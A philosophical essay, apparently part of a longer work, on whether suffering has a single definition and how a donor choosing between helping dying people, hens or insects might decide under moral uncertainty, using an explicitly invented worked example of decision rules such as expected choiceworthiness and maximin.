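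Brady denies that all suffering shares one felt quality, but Rawlette offers several kinds of evidence that it does. Opiates relieve pain, and they also relieve signs of distress in young animals separated from their mothers. The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp found that emotional and physical pain share some neural pathways. Michel Cabanac, a physiologist, found that people can rate bodily and mental pleasures on a single scale and tend to choose whatever gives the highest total. The surgeon Paul Brand gave gloves and socks with pressure sensors to leprosy patients who had lost feeling in their hands and feet. The patients ignored the device's warnings, and when Brand's team made it cause pain in a part of the body that could still feel, they switched it off.

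The opiate studies are the best of this evidence because they suggest a common mechanism. However, a shared pathway need not produce a shared feeling. Cabanac's results are consistent with a shared quality but do not require one, since people can also rank a holiday against a new kitchen without noticing any feeling common to both. Brand's patients needed a signal that they would want to stop, which fits Brady's definition of suffering as well as it fits Rawlette's.

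### Pain as a mixed kind

Corns doubts that even pain has a nature for scientists to find. She thinks pains are real, and in *Why pain is not a natural kind* (2017) she lists familiar examples such as aching heads, throbbing feet and the pains of surgery. But in *The Complex Reality of Pain* (2020), she argues that each pain is too complex and too individual to support scientific generalizations. A doctor who studies one patient's migraine may learn little about another patient's phantom limb pain, or even about another migraine.

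Corns uses a lenient test for a natural kind, which requires only that scientists can usefully refer to the kind when they explain and predict things, not that its instances share a microstructure. She thinks pain still fails this test, as do the types it might be divided into. This makes pain unlike jade, since mineralogists can say a great deal about nephrite, one of its types. Pain is closer to Putnam's case of too many structures. Corns recommends that pain scientists refer instead to the mechanisms they have discovered while studying pain. In *Promiscuous kinds and individual minds*, Corns (2023) still finds the everyday concept of pain useful for explaining and predicting individuals. For example, a mother may know that her son will want a dark room when his head hurts, although no scientific law covers headaches.

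Fulkerson defended the opposite view in a 2023 chapter, *Pain is a natural kind*, so philosophers have not settled the matter. Corns's argument is about pain rather than suffering, and she herself gives suffering a single definition, as disrupted agency. If she is right about pain, though, felt unpleasantness is less likely to turn out to be one process in the brain.

She would not have shown that suffering has no definition. Debts to a bank, a brother and the tax office have different causes and effects, and there may be no general science of debt, but they are all cases of owing money. Similarly, a philosopher could find what all suffering has in common even if scientists could not use it.

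### If consciousness is an illusion

Illusionists such as Frankish challenge Rawlette's view in a different way. They hold that phenomenal consciousness, the felt quality that experiences appear to have, does not exist. On their view, when someone burns her hand, it still sends signals, and she still cries out, remembers the event and begs for relief. But she is mistaken if she thinks that her state also has the special inner quality that philosophers describe.

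If there is no such quality, what makes her state bad? François Kammerer argues in *The Normative Challenge for Illusionist Views of Consciousness* (2019) that illusionists need to answer this question. People ordinarily think some situations are bad because of the conscious experiences in them. If illusionists agree that badness depends on phenomenal consciousness, they may have to revise a large part of ethics, perhaps even the belief that agony is bad. If they disagree, they have to explain what else badness depends on.

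Illusionism and analytic hedonism together imply the most extreme answer, that nothing is intrinsically bad. The donor should take this as a reason to doubt at least one of the two theories, because she is more certain that agony is bad than that either theory is true.

An illusionist could say instead that the state is bad because of what it does, or because its subject so strongly desires to be out of it. Kammerer has proposed replacing consciousness with desire in ethics. On this view the clear cases still count as bad, but the insect case becomes harder to judge. Desires range from a person's plans to whatever makes a beetle turn from the light, and there is no obvious point at which they begin to matter. Our desires may also seem important to us largely because we seem to feel them, and in that case illusionism undermines their importance too.

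The dispute also affects people who believe in consciousness. Some hold only a weak illusionism, on which experience exists but lacks some of the features it appears to have. Kammerer (*Sentientism Still Under Threat*, 2024) thinks every plausible theory on which the mind is physical must be at least weakly illusionist. If he is right, feeling pain is a less reliable guide to the nature of its badness than Rawlette supposes.

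### Gloor on uncertainty and moral realism

Rawlette is a moral realist, someone who thinks there are moral truths that do not depend on who is speaking. Many people who are unsure what suffering is would like to be realists too, since a moral truth about suffering would give them something to discover. Lukas Gloor, who wrote a series of essays on moral anti-realism, argues that they can't be confident of it while they remain uncertain. His argument goes roughly as follows:

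1. Someone who is morally uncertain has at best an unclear view of the moral truth.
2. Self-evident judgements, such as that torturing innocent children is wrong, show only that some moral questions have answers. They do not show that the contested ones do.
3. To be justifiably confident that contested questions have answers too, one must already have a clear idea of what the answers look like.
4. Therefore nobody can be morally uncertain about contested questions and also justifiably confident that moral realism covers them.

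The first premise is a claim about what moral uncertainty would be if realism were true. The second is hard to deny, and the donor's case illustrates it. She is certain about the burns patient, but that gives her no evidence about whether there is a truth to find about the meditator.

The third premise is open to more doubt. A realist could say that some moral facts exist but we can never know them. Gloor finds this unintelligible, because to know that a fact is a moral one, we must have some idea of what would make it true. A better reply is that people can often tell that something exists before they know exactly what it is. Someone who glimpses a big grey animal behind the bushes can be sure it belongs to some species without knowing whether it is a rhino or a hippo. Early chemists and mathematicians may have been in a similar position.

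Gloor answers that alchemists did not have Lavoisier's concept of chemistry. He also imagines a prehistoric person counting mammoths who thinks of "counting and things related to it". He thinks there is no correct answer to whether that thought includes fractions, imaginary numbers or geometry, since nothing in the person's mind determined it. Mathematicians and chemists later agreed on methods for settling such questions, but moral philosophers have not.

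The mammoth counter is a good model of an unsettled definition, but Gloor needs some reason to think that ethics resembles the counting rather than the case of Putnam's water drinker, who knew no chemistry and whose definition was merely unknown. A person can be sure that a newspaper sudoku has exactly one solution before solving it, because she knows how setters make them. Gloor accepts something like this, since he says he would become a realist if someone showed that careful thinkers would converge on the same moral views under ideal conditions. His conclusion therefore depends on his further claim that the arguments for convergence fail. He points to long-standing disagreements about welfare among sophisticated utilitarians. These are evidence for his claim but not decisive, because scientists also disagreed for centuries about the nature of heat before they agreed.

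A commenter on Gloor's argument did not see why moral uncertainty should require realism. The commenter thought someone could believe that moral claims are true or false and still give some credence to the view that they are all false. Gloor replied that he had never said otherwise. He was arguing against confident realism, and he wanted people who call themselves morally uncertain to say what they are uncertain about.

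*The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, the last essay of the series, offers three more precise ideas to replace moral uncertainty. One is uncertainty about a person's idealized values, which are what she would value if she were perfectly wise and informed. If the donor would certainly conclude under those conditions that an unfelt recoil doesn't matter, there is already a fact about her own values for her to discover. Such a fact could exist even if moral realism is false.

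Her values may instead be under-defined, so that nothing about her singles out one set of values as hers. Gloor would see a sign of this if she were still undecided when perfectly informed, or if small changes in how she reflected led her to very different conclusions. He compares people who want to be athletically fit and then learn that marathon runners and sprinters need different bodies. They can choose one kind of fitness or stay undecided, but neither kind is the one they wanted all along. He thinks values in general are partly discovered and partly created.

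The third idea is metaethical uncertainty, here meaning uncertainty about whether moral realism is true. Some people act as though it were true because they think their actions would otherwise matter less. Gloor replies that a person's concern about poverty or illness comes from facts about the people affected, which are the same whether or not everyone would share her concern. Someone with firm convictions therefore has no extra reason to act as though realism were true. Doing so makes sense for someone who still finds every choice of values arbitrary, because she loses nothing by looking further.

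Another commenter asked how it could be safe to form moral convictions while consciousness remains so confusing. Gloor agreed that consciousness was a good reason to wait, partly because the question did not seem urgent, but said Tomasik might understand the subject well enough to have formed a view. The donor may find the question more urgent, because she has to decide whether to pay for research on insects.

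### Choosing a concept

If the donor's definition is unsettled, she can still choose a good one. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called this explication. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), he described it as replacing an inexact concept with an exact one that does the same job better. The new concept should be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful and, if possible, simple. He gave the example of zoologists who stopped counting every animal that lives in water as a fish. Their narrower concept left out whales, and they preferred it because the remaining animals had far more in common. They had found a more useful concept, without discovering that earlier speakers were wrong about the word "fish".

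P. F. Strawson objected that someone who replaces a concept changes the subject instead of answering the original question. The objection matters little for the concept of fish, since nobody's welfare depends on keeping its old boundary, but it matters more for suffering. A farm inspector could define suffering in hens as a raised level of stress hormones. The definition would be exact, simple and useful for research, but the same hormones can rise when animals mate or exercise. A donor who adopted it would be reducing something other than the suffering that first moved her to give.

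Moral concepts therefore need tighter constraints than Carnap's. An explication of suffering must keep the clear cases, even when they are inconvenient for the theory. It should also keep whatever made those cases matter to the donor, as far as she can identify it. Someone who first cared about burns because of how they feel has a reason to reject a definition that makes feeling irrelevant, even if that definition classifies animals more neatly.

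The people who choose the definition are also usually not the creatures harmed if it is wrong. An egg producer would save money under a definition that excluded hens, and a charity might prefer one that made its results easy to measure. The donor can guard against this by asking whether she would accept the same definition if it led her to give elsewhere.

These constraints rule out many definitions but probably leave several. Brady's definition and the definition of suffering as felt unpleasantness both include the burns patient, and both connect suffering to something that plausibly made his state matter.

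### Telling the situations apart

Experiments could show whether the clear cases have one nature. Researchers could look for a drug or injury that removes the unpleasantness of an experience but leaves the desire for it to stop, or the reverse. Suffering would look more like water if the two always disappeared together, in burns, breathlessness and grief alike, and more like jade if one regularly disappeared without the other. The morphine patient's case does not help much, because he has lost both and kept only the sensation.

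The donor can prepare for either result by asking how she would act on it. Suppose she learned that hens have the unpleasant feeling but not the desire. If she finds she would still pay to get them out of their cages, her values already cover more than she realized. If she can't say, even after imagining the case in detail, her values may be under-defined in that case.

She cannot reflect several times from the same starting point, as Gloor's test would require, but she could ask several people who share her concern for suffering to study the same cases separately, in different orders. If they all reached the same view of the meditator, that would be some evidence that there is an answer to find, though weak evidence if they had all read the same books. If they disagreed, she would need to know why. The answer was probably unknown if one side can point to an error that the other then admits,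 but it is more likely unsettled if each side can state the other's reasons accurately and neither can find a mistake.

The result may differ from case to case. The dead man's will clearly covered his printed books, and the donor's concern may just as clearly cover any creature that feels agony. If so, research on whether insects feel anything could give her an answer she would accept, even if the case of the meditator's ache remained unsettled.

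## Choosing now between rival definitions

The donor may have to spend her money before she knows which definition of suffering she would settle on, or whether there is one to settle on. She could pay for research first, but patients are dying and hens are in cages now, so at some point she has to act while the question is still open. Philosophers have proposed several rules for choosing when someone is unsure what matters. Most start from how confident the person is in each view and how well each option does if that view is right.

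### An invented example

Suppose the donor has narrowed her choice to three projects and three definitions of suffering. Her credence (degree of confidence) is 0.5 that suffering is felt unpleasantness, 0.3 that it is a state its subject reflectively wants to end, and 0.2 that it is any aversive processing. These numbers, and all others in the example, are invented. The reflective definition is stricter than Brady's because it requires the subject to think about its own state, so hens score zero on it.

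The scores show how much suffering her money would prevent. Care for dying people who beg for relief counts as 100 on every definition.

| Project | Felt unpleasantness (0.5) | Reflectively wants it to end (0.3) | Any aversive processing (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care for dying people | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Better hen housing | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| Insect protection | 50 | 0 | 10,000 |

Insects score only 50 on felt unpleasantness because she doubts that they feel anything, but 10,000 on aversive processing because the project would protect an enormous number of them.

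If the right definition is unknown, her credence of 0.5 is an estimate of how likely she would be to accept felt unpleasantness as the definition if she were fully informed. If it is unsettled, there is nothing to estimate, and the number can only express how strongly that definition appeals to her. The arithmetic is the same, but she has less reason to treat the result as binding if the definition is unsettled.

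The simplest rule is to follow the most credible definition. The hen project prevents the most suffering if suffering is defined as felt unpleasantness, so the donor improves hen housing and ignores the other two columns. A more cautious donor might choose the project whose worst score is highest, a rule that decision theorists call maximin. The hen and insect projects both score 0 on the reflective definition, while care for dying people scores 100 on every definition, so she funds the care.

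MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, defend a rule that uses the whole table. They call the strength of the reasons for an option its choiceworthiness, and recommend the option whose expected choiceworthiness is highest:

EC(a) = p₁v₁(a) + p₂v₂(a) + p₃v₃(a)

Here a is a project, p₁ is the donor's credence in the first definition, v₁(a) is the project's score on it, and so on. The totals are:

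- Dying people: 0.5 × 100 + 0.3 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 100
- Hens: 0.5 × 300 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 300 = 210
- Insects: 0.5 × 50 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 10,000 = 2,025

Insects win by almost ten to one, and 2,000 of their 2,025 points come from the definition she finds least credible.

She can also give the definitions equal influence before she adds anything up, by equalizing their variances. For each definition she works out the mean m of the three scores and their standard deviation s, which measures how widely they are spread. She then rescales each score:

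s = √[((v(a) − m)² summed over the three projects) ÷ 3]

z(a) = (v(a) − m) ÷ s

On felt unpleasantness, the mean is 150 and the standard deviation is about 108, so the hens' 300 becomes about 1.39. On aversive processing, the mean is about 3,467 and the standard deviation about 4,620, so the insects' 10,000 becomes only 1.41. She weights the rescaled scores by her credences and adds them as before. A negative total means a project does worse than the average of the three.

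| Rule | Dying people | Hens | Insects | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most credible definition | 100 | 300 | 50 | Hens |
| Best worst case | 100 | 0 | 0 | Dying people |
| Expected choiceworthiness | 100 | 210 | 2,025 | Insects |
| Equalized variance | 0.05 | 0.35 | −0.39 | Hens |

The rules disagree because they use different information. Following the most credible definition ignores how much is at stake under the others. Maximin ignores credences, and would still choose to help dying people if the donor's credence in the reflective definition were one in a million. Expected choiceworthiness uses both the credences and the size of every score. Equalizing the variances uses the credences and the relative sizes within each column, but ignores how much larger one column's numbers are than another's.

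Dividing the money would still require her to choose between rules. If helping insects is the best use of her first pound by expected choiceworthiness, it is also the best use of her last, unless there are no good ways left for the project to use the money.

### Following the favourite

Gustafsson and Torpman argue in *In defence of my favourite theory* (2014) that a person should act on the moral theory she finds most credible. They say this rule keeps her choices consistent over time and never requires her to compare one theory's units with another's. In their view, its main rivals either need such comparisons or are open to moral versions of a money pump. In a money pump, a person accepts a series of trades one by one that together leave her worse off by her own standards. For example, a donor might pay a fee to move her money from hens to dying people, another to move it to insects, and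 a third to move it back to hens.

However, the rule's result depends on how finely the definitions are divided. The donor's 0.5 for felt unpleasantness covers two views, that unpleasantness is one distinctive feeling and that it is a tone many experiences have. If she splits her credence evenly between them, each gets 0.25, and the reflective definition now has her highest credence, at 0.3. Under the rule, she should then fund care for dying people, although she has not changed her mind about anything.

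Gustafsson and Torpman reply that two theories count as one if a person is certain she will never face a choice on which they differ. MacAskill and colleagues think this makes matters worse, because few theories meet the condition. They imagine someone who is almost sure that benefits to worse-off people matter more, but unsure exactly how much more. She gives 1% credence to each of 98 slightly different versions of this view, so she has to follow a rival theory to which she gives 2%. The donor could have the same problem, since the two views of unpleasantness may disagree about a vague unease with no distinctive feel.

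She could avoid it by choosing the project most likely to be best. Helping hens is best with probability 0.5, helping dying people with 0.3 and helping insects with 0.2, and splitting a definition doesn't change these figures. But she would still be ignoring the stakes. MacAskill and colleagues describe a woman, Susan, who is evenly divided over whether chimpanzee welfare matters. Two of her options are each permissible on one view and extremely wrong on the other, and a third is slightly wrong on both. The third seems the sensible choice, even though she is certain it isn't the best one. If that is right, any rule that picks only options ranked first on some view is mistaken.

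### Whether the definitions share a scale

The invented table assumes that 100 units on one definition are worth 100 on another. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, describes two reasons to doubt such comparisons. First, two theories may measure different things, with no third theory to convert one unit into the other. This seems true of felt unpleasantness and aversive processing. Second, even when two theories measure the same thing, neither theory fixes the size of its unit.

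To see how much this matters, the donor can divide every score for aversive processing by 100. The projects then score 1, 3 and 100 on that definition. Their order and the ratios between the gaps stay the same, so the definition has not changed. But the expected totals are now 80.2 for dying people, 150.6 for hens and 45 for insects. Hens have the highest total whenever a unit of aversive processing is worth less than about 6% of a unit of felt unpleasantness.

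The donor might hope to get the exchange rate from her clear cases, by giving the burns patient the same score on every definition, as the table does for dying people. MacAskill and colleagues show why this may fail, with two theories of the value of extending life. Utilitarians count every extra year equally. The prioritarians in the example take the square root of a person's lifespan, so an extra year counts for more when someone has had fewer years. If both theories assign the same value to giving a 16-year-old nine more years, one prioritarian unit equals nine utilitarian units. If they are matched on a 64-year-old instead, the exchange rate nearly doubles. Similarly, the donor might get one rate from burns and another from grief, which feels dreadful but involves less straining away from a source of harm.

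Still, MacAskill and colleagues believe that comparisons between theories are often meaningful, partly because people have firm intuitions about many of them. They treat each possible scaling of a theory as a separate theory, and would have the donor divide her credence among the scalings. But a scaling with large numbers can still dominate the total when she gives it only part of her credence. If she gives half of her 0.2 credence in aversive processing to the original scale and half to that scale divided by 100, insects total 1,035 and hens about 180.

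MacAskill and colleagues recommend equalizing variances only for theories that cannot be compared. They reason that a theory that scored every option the same would have no influence on the choice, and that the standard deviation measures how far a theory's scores are from being equal. Theories with the same standard deviation therefore have the same influence when they have the same credence. On their account, the donor should fund insects if the theories really share the common scale in the table, and hens if they have no common scale.

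The answer for incomparable theories can change, however, when the donor is given another option that she would never choose. Suppose an egg producer also invites her to invest in more crowded cages, which would score −1,000 on felt unpleasantness, 0 on the reflective definition and −1,000 on aversive processing. She would refuse. But the offer widens the spread of scores for felt unpleasantness so much that, when she equalizes the variances over all four options, the difference between 100 and 300 hardly counts. Dying people now total 0.65, insects 0.36 and hens 0.17, so her money goes to people instead of hens.

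MacAskill and colleagues accept that their rule can behave like this. Calculating the variance over every conceivable project would prevent it, but nobody could do this, so they tentatively prefer to use only the options actually available. This is a serious weakness for a donor, because whoever draws up her list of options can influence the result.

### Small credences and huge stakes

Even if the scale is sound, many people would object to how expected choiceworthiness ranks insects first. If the donor's credence in aversive processing fell from 0.2 to 0.02, with the rest shared between the other definitions in the same proportions, insects would still come first. Hens would overtake them only if her credence fell below about 0.016. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism, where a person acts on a view she thinks is probably false, because so much would be at stake if it were true.

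*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a firefighting robot that has time to enter only one of two rooms. One theory, with a credence of 0.99, slightly prefers the left room because the robot can expect to save more people there. It scores the left room −1 and the right room −2. Another theory, with a credence of 0.01, imposes a near-absolute duty to rescue the person the robot can see in the right room. It scores the left room −10,000 and the right room −1,000. Weighted by credence, the scores total −100.99 for the left room and −11.98 for the right, so the robot enters the right room, as the theory with 1% credence recommends.

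They then define the problem formally. A rule is k-fanatical if, whatever views and options a person starts with, it is possible to add views with a total credence of at most k that determine the ranking by themselves and overrule the original views. A rule is Pascalian, after Pascal's wager, if this is true for every k between 0 and 0.5, however small. Szabo and colleagues prove four results:

- Expected choiceworthiness is Pascalian, because a view with large enough gaps between its scores can outweigh any others.
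- Maximin is Pascalian too, because a view with low enough scores can determine every option's worst case.
- A trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest scores up to a credence of k at each end before averaging, avoids fanaticism up to k but not beyond it.
- The highest median, which ranks options by their middle score when scores are weighted by credence, is not fanatical for any k below 0.5.

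The medians in the donor's example are 100 for dying people, 300 for hens and 50 for insects, so hens come first. Hens also come first if she trims a credence of 0.2 from each end, because that removes the insects' score of 10,000. If she trims only 0.1, half of the 0.2 credence behind that score remains, and insects come first again.

As Szabo and colleagues acknowledge, the median has a drawback too, because it depends on a single view once that view has more than half of a person's credence. If the donor's credence in felt unpleasantness rose from 0.5 to 0.51, she would follow that definition however much was at stake on the others. Szabo and colleagues suggest that a moderate amount of trimming is probably the best compromise. All four proofs also assume a common scale, so they do not apply if the definitions lack one.

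MacAskill and colleagues think it would be overconfident for the donor to avoid fanaticism by giving extreme views no credence at all. They point out that uncertainty about facts raises the same problem, since there is some chance that an infinitely good heaven exists and that only churchgoers enter it. They expect whatever solves that problem to work for uncertainty about values too.

Acting on an unlikely possibility is often reasonable. Homeowners insure against fires that will probably never happen. But a homeowner knows roughly how much money a fire would cost her, and she can compare that with the premium. The donor has no such assurance that 10,000 units of aversive processing are worth a hundred times as much as caring for dying people. Her doubt about that comparison is a better reason to resist giving the insects priority than her low credence is.

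Makins proposes filling in the table with how much a person would desire each option if a theory were true, rather than how much value the theory gives it. If the donor were convinced that recoil is suffering, she might want to protect insects twice as much as she wants to care for dying people. Insects would then score 200 instead of 10,000, and their expected total would be 65, behind the hens' 210. This puts every score on one scale, the strength of her own desires. However, people's desires rarely grow in proportion to the number of victims. If she wants her view about insects to correct that tendency, she shouldn't use scores that reflect it.

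### Harman's objection

All these rules assume that the donor's uncertainty about what matters should affect what she does. Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, denies this. She distinguishes what a person should do given the actual facts from what she should do given what is in her mind. Anne gives her dying husband what she has every reason to think is a cure, and it turns out to be poison. Given her beliefs, Anne did as she should, so she is not to blame. Harman holds more generally that people are blameworthy only if they acted as they should not have, given their states of mind. She then argues:

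1. If moral uncertainty affects what people should do given their states of mind, then anyone who is sure of a false moral view and acts on it is blameless.
2. Holding a false moral view does not make a person blameless.
3. Therefore moral uncertainty does not affect what people should do in this way.

In one of Harman's examples, Bob has promised to teach his daughter Sue to drive, having already taught her twin brother. He has been listening to a speaker who says teaching a woman to drive is a grave wrong, and he gives this claim 10% credence. If the wrong is grave enough on the speaker's view, Bob would maximize expected choiceworthiness by breaking his promise. Harman thinks he should teach Sue anyway, and that Sue could rightly resent him if he refused.

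In another example, a slaveholder named Bernard is 90% sure that he is required to beat slaves who disobey, and 10% sure that beating them is deeply wrong. He should stop. Harman agrees, but she thinks the reason is what he would be doing to the slaves, and that his 10% credence is irrelevant.

On Harman's view, the donor should still take into account uncertainty about facts, such as whether insects feel pain, just as someone at a shooting range should hold fire if there might be a cleaner behind the targets. But her uncertainty about whether an unfelt recoil matters makes no difference to what she should do. If such a recoil doesn't matter, her credence of 0.2 in the aversive processing definition gives her no reason to protect insects.

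Much depends on Harman's second premise, which she calls controversial. Someone who grew up among slaveholders may seem partly excused. On the other side, MacAskill and colleagues argue that moral uncertainty is like any other kind of uncertainty. Moral truths may be necessary, but so are truths about the digits of π, and someone who has not worked out the thousandth digit should still pay up to ten cents for a bet that wins a dollar if it is a 7.

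Harman may well be right about blame, but the donor wants to know how to choose, not how to avoid blame. She can follow "do what is actually right" only if she already knows what is right. Harman's view also requires that there be a moral truth about the contested cases, and there may be none if the donor's definition is unsettled.

Bob's case shows that a rule that weights every view in proportion to the stakes it claims also gives weight to the speaker's view. The donor should therefore ask whether a view deserves any credence before she counts its stakes.

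### Welfare ranges and precaution

Researchers have tried to replace invented scores with real estimates. *Welfare Range Estimates*, by the research group Rethink Priorities, covers eleven farmed species, including pigs, chickens, shrimp, bees and black soldier flies. It estimates each species' welfare range, meaning how intense its pleasures and pains can be, relative to a human's. Faunalytics' *The Moral Weight Project Explained* reports that the researchers reviewed 90 traits, and gives pigs about 52% of the human range and chickens about 33%.

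*Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions* also shows how widely such estimates vary. The figures below are adjusted for the chance that the animal feels nothing, and 1 is the human welfare range.

| Animal | 5th percentile | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chickens | 0.002 | 0.327 | 0.326 | 0.856 |
| Bees | 0 | 0.071 | 0.148 | 0.449 |
| Shrimp | 0 | 0.029 | 0.190 | 1.095 |
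| Black soldier flies | 0 | 0.014 | 0.044 | 0.215 |

A chicken's welfare range could be close to a human's or close to zero. The mean estimate is about three times the median for flies and more than six times the median for shrimp, because a small chance of a large range raises the mean. A donor would use the mean if she were maximizing expected value and the median if she were worried about fanaticism, so she has to choose between them even after settling on a single definition.

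Insects could also dominate on felt unpleasantness, judging by the means. At a mean of 0.044 each, about 23 black soldier flies together have the range of one person, and a single farm can hold millions. But a range is only what an animal could feel, so the donor would also need to know how bad life on the farm is for flies and how much her money would improve it.

The estimates do not help her choose between definitions. They assume hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain matter for welfare, so they can fill in the column for felt unpleasantness but not the others. Rethink Priorities, which did the work between May 2021 and October 2022, calls them placeholders, although it thinks they are the best available. In *Reasons To Be Skeptical of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project*, Brobin (2026) calls the project the most comprehensive comparison of species so far. But Brobin, who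 is not a biologist, thinks many people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, trust the numbers too much.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch avoids such numbers in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024). He first asks whether an animal is a "sentience candidate". For an animal to qualify, there must be a realistic possibility that it has good or bad feelings, and it must be irresponsible to ignore that possibility. There must also be enough evidence to identify risks to the animal's welfare and design precautions. Birch counts insects among the candidates. When the evidence falls short but the question is pressing, he recommends prioritizing research.

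Birch recommends taking precautions for sentience candidates in proportion to the risk. He would ask panels of ordinary citizens, advised by experts, to judge what is proportionate. The panels would consider whether a precaution is permissible in principle, adequate to the risk, no more burdensome than necessary, and consistent with how society treats similar risks.

This suits a government deciding whether to make insect farmers slaughter their animals humanely, because the government doesn't have to work out how many flies matter as much as one hen. It helps the donor less, because better hen housing and humane slaughter for insects might both be proportionate, and she would still have to decide how to divide her money between them. Birch's framework also covers only creatures that may feel something, so she can't use it to decide whether an unfelt recoil matters.

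### Not knowing the long-run effects

The donor might not know which project reduces suffering most even after settling on a definition, because she cannot foresee what her gift will eventually cause. Hilary Greaves examined this problem in *Cluelessness* (2016). Helping someone across a road delays other people slightly, which can change when children are conceived and therefore who is born, perhaps including a future tyrant. Greaves thinks such effects need not trouble us, because we have no more reason to expect them from helping than from not helping.

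Greaves finds other cases harder. Saving children from malaria may affect the size of a population, and there are serious arguments both that this would be good in the long run and that it would be bad. We cannot assume that these effects cancel out, and we may have no principled way to weigh them. She calls this complex cluelessness. Similarly, better hen housing could raise the price of eggs and lead people to eat more fish, or it could make later generations care more about animals.

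Cluelessness is uncertainty about facts, so it is different from not knowing what suffering is. Even with a perfect definition, the donor would not know whether egg buyers will buy fish instead.

In *A virtue-based approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness*, Magnus Vinding doubts that we are completely clueless, but asks what we should do if we are. In an earlier essay, he suggested giving some weight to a view that counts only the consequences we can realistically estimate. Suppose a person has 95% credence in a view that counts all consequences and 5% in this narrower one. If she is clueless, the first view gives her no guidance, so she can follow the second.

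This may look like fanaticism, since a view with 5% credence determines the whole choice. Szabo and colleagues think even a view with very little credence can reasonably break a tie, so they would not call this fanaticism if the narrower view were only doing that. But the first view cannot compare the two projects, which is different from implying that they are equal. MacAskill and colleagues warn that if one theory cannot compare the options at all, the expected choiceworthiness of nearly every option may be undefined. Vinding therefore needs a further reason to assume that this inability to compare the projects has no effect on the sum.

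Vinding's virtue-based approach does not depend on such a sum. He imagines a general who can stop soldiers from torturing people on a large scale, but whose usual moral views give no guidance because the long-run effects are so uncertain. A compassionate person would stop the torture anyway. Vinding adds that compassion can be systematic. He thinks it is more virtuous to save 1,000 chickens from being boiled alive than to save 10, even for someone who has no idea what the long-run effects will be.

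This is a plausible answer to cluelessness, although a strict consequentialist could object that it gives up on reducing suffering overall and aims at being a good person instead. Vinding accepts that the approach rests partly on what kind of person one should be. He offers it as a fallback for when other views give no guidance.

Compassion works best for the donor's clear cases, such as torture victims or a patient who begs for relief. It cannot settle whether she should spend the same money on beetles, because she still has to know whether their recoil warrants compassion.

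## The argument for accepting a later self's definition

When the donor gives felt unpleasantness a credence of 0.5, she is partly forecasting what she would think if she knew more. She could go further and promise herself now that she will adopt whatever definition she eventually reaches. The argument for making that promise runs as follows:

1. I care about whatever really matters in suffering, not about my present description of it.
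2. A later version of me could know more about suffering and reason better about it.
3. She would still have the concern I have now.
4. So her definition has a better claim on me than my present one.
5. So I should accept her definition, and act now so that it can be used.

The first premise fits the way most people treat their own descriptions. Suppose the donor had always described suffering as whatever makes a creature cry out. If she learned that badly hurt rabbits often stay silent, she would drop the description and go on caring about the rabbits. Unlike the donor, a trustee may be bound by a description. If his charity's founding deed limits it to "the relief of pain", he can't spend its money on grief, however much he thinks grief matters.

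The second premise is only that a later self could know more and reason better. Whether she does depends on how the donor spends the years in between.

The step from 4 to 5 is less secure than it looks. A later definition could be better than the donor's present one and still be poor, or worse than one she could get from somebody else today. She also can't accept a definition that nobody has written yet. She can only make a conditional promise and prepare to keep it, for example by holding back part of her money and recording which cases first moved her and why.

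### Discovering a definition or making it right

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them. *Ideal Decisions*, a 2005 blog post, similarly asks whether something is good for a person because their ideal self would choose it, or whether their ideal self would choose it because it is good for them. The donor's argument can be read in two ways, depending on the answer.

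On the evidential reading, suffering has a correct definition whatever anyone concludes, and the later self is a better judge of what that definition is. Similarly, a radiologist can see a fracture that the patient can't, but the bone was broken before she looked at it.

On the constitutive reading, a definition is correct because the later self would reach it under good conditions. A person's favourite piece of music is a little like this. She may have to hear a piece several times, well played, before she knows whether it is her favourite, but after that no further fact about the music could show she was wrong.

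| | Evidential reading | Constitutive reading |
|---|---|---|
| Premise 1 (I care about what matters, not my description) | Needed | Needed, but "what matters" means what would matter to me if I understood it |
| Premise 2 (she knows more and reasons better) | Needed, because it makes her reliable | Needed, because it gives her verdict its authority |
| Premise 3 (she has the same concern) | Hardly needed | Essential |
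| Further assumption | There is an independent fact about what suffering is | She would reach one verdict, not several |

Someone can judge an independent fact well without caring about it. On the evidential reading, the donor could therefore defer to a neuroscientist who was indifferent to suffering, provided he understood the question and answered honestly. She would have no more reason to defer to her later self than to a stranger who knew as much. On the constitutive reading, the stranger could not replace her later self, because his conclusions would express his values instead of hers.

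### Theories of the ideal self

Philosophers have worked out the constitutive reading in most detail as a theory of what is good for a person. Loeb (1995) traces such theories to the intuitions that nothing can be good for someone if it has no connection with what moves or could move her, and that her motives improve when she understands the facts. Together these intuitions suggest that a person's good is what she would want if she were fully informed. Rosati (1995) calls several theories of this kind "Ideal Advisor" accounts.

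In Richard Brandt's procedure for informing desires, as Velleman (1988) describes it, a person repeatedly and vividly calls to mind all the available information that could affect his desires through its content. Brandt held that the resulting desires are rational, and that "good" should mean "rational to desire". For example, if the donor ignores insects because beetles disgust her, she could keep picturing what happens to insects on farms and see whether she remains indifferent. Brandt counted information as available only if current science accepts it or could establish it with known methods, so a donor who completed his procedure would still lack the next century's neuroscience.

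Peter Railton removed that limit. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) quotes the central passage from his paper *Moral Realism* (1986). Railton imagines giving a person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination and complete knowledge of himself and his circumstances. He calls the resulting person A+. For Railton, A's good is what A+ would want A to want, or to seek, if A+ were going to be in A's actual situation.

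*Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis 2009, first published in 1989) defines value in general. A thing of the right kind is a value exactly when we would be inclined to value it under ideal conditions. The definition is incomplete until someone explains what valuing is, which conditions are ideal, and who "we" are. Lewis took valuing a thing to be wanting to want it, and ideal conditions to be the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. The donor may already value the welfare of beetles in this sense, if she feels nothing for them but wishes she did.

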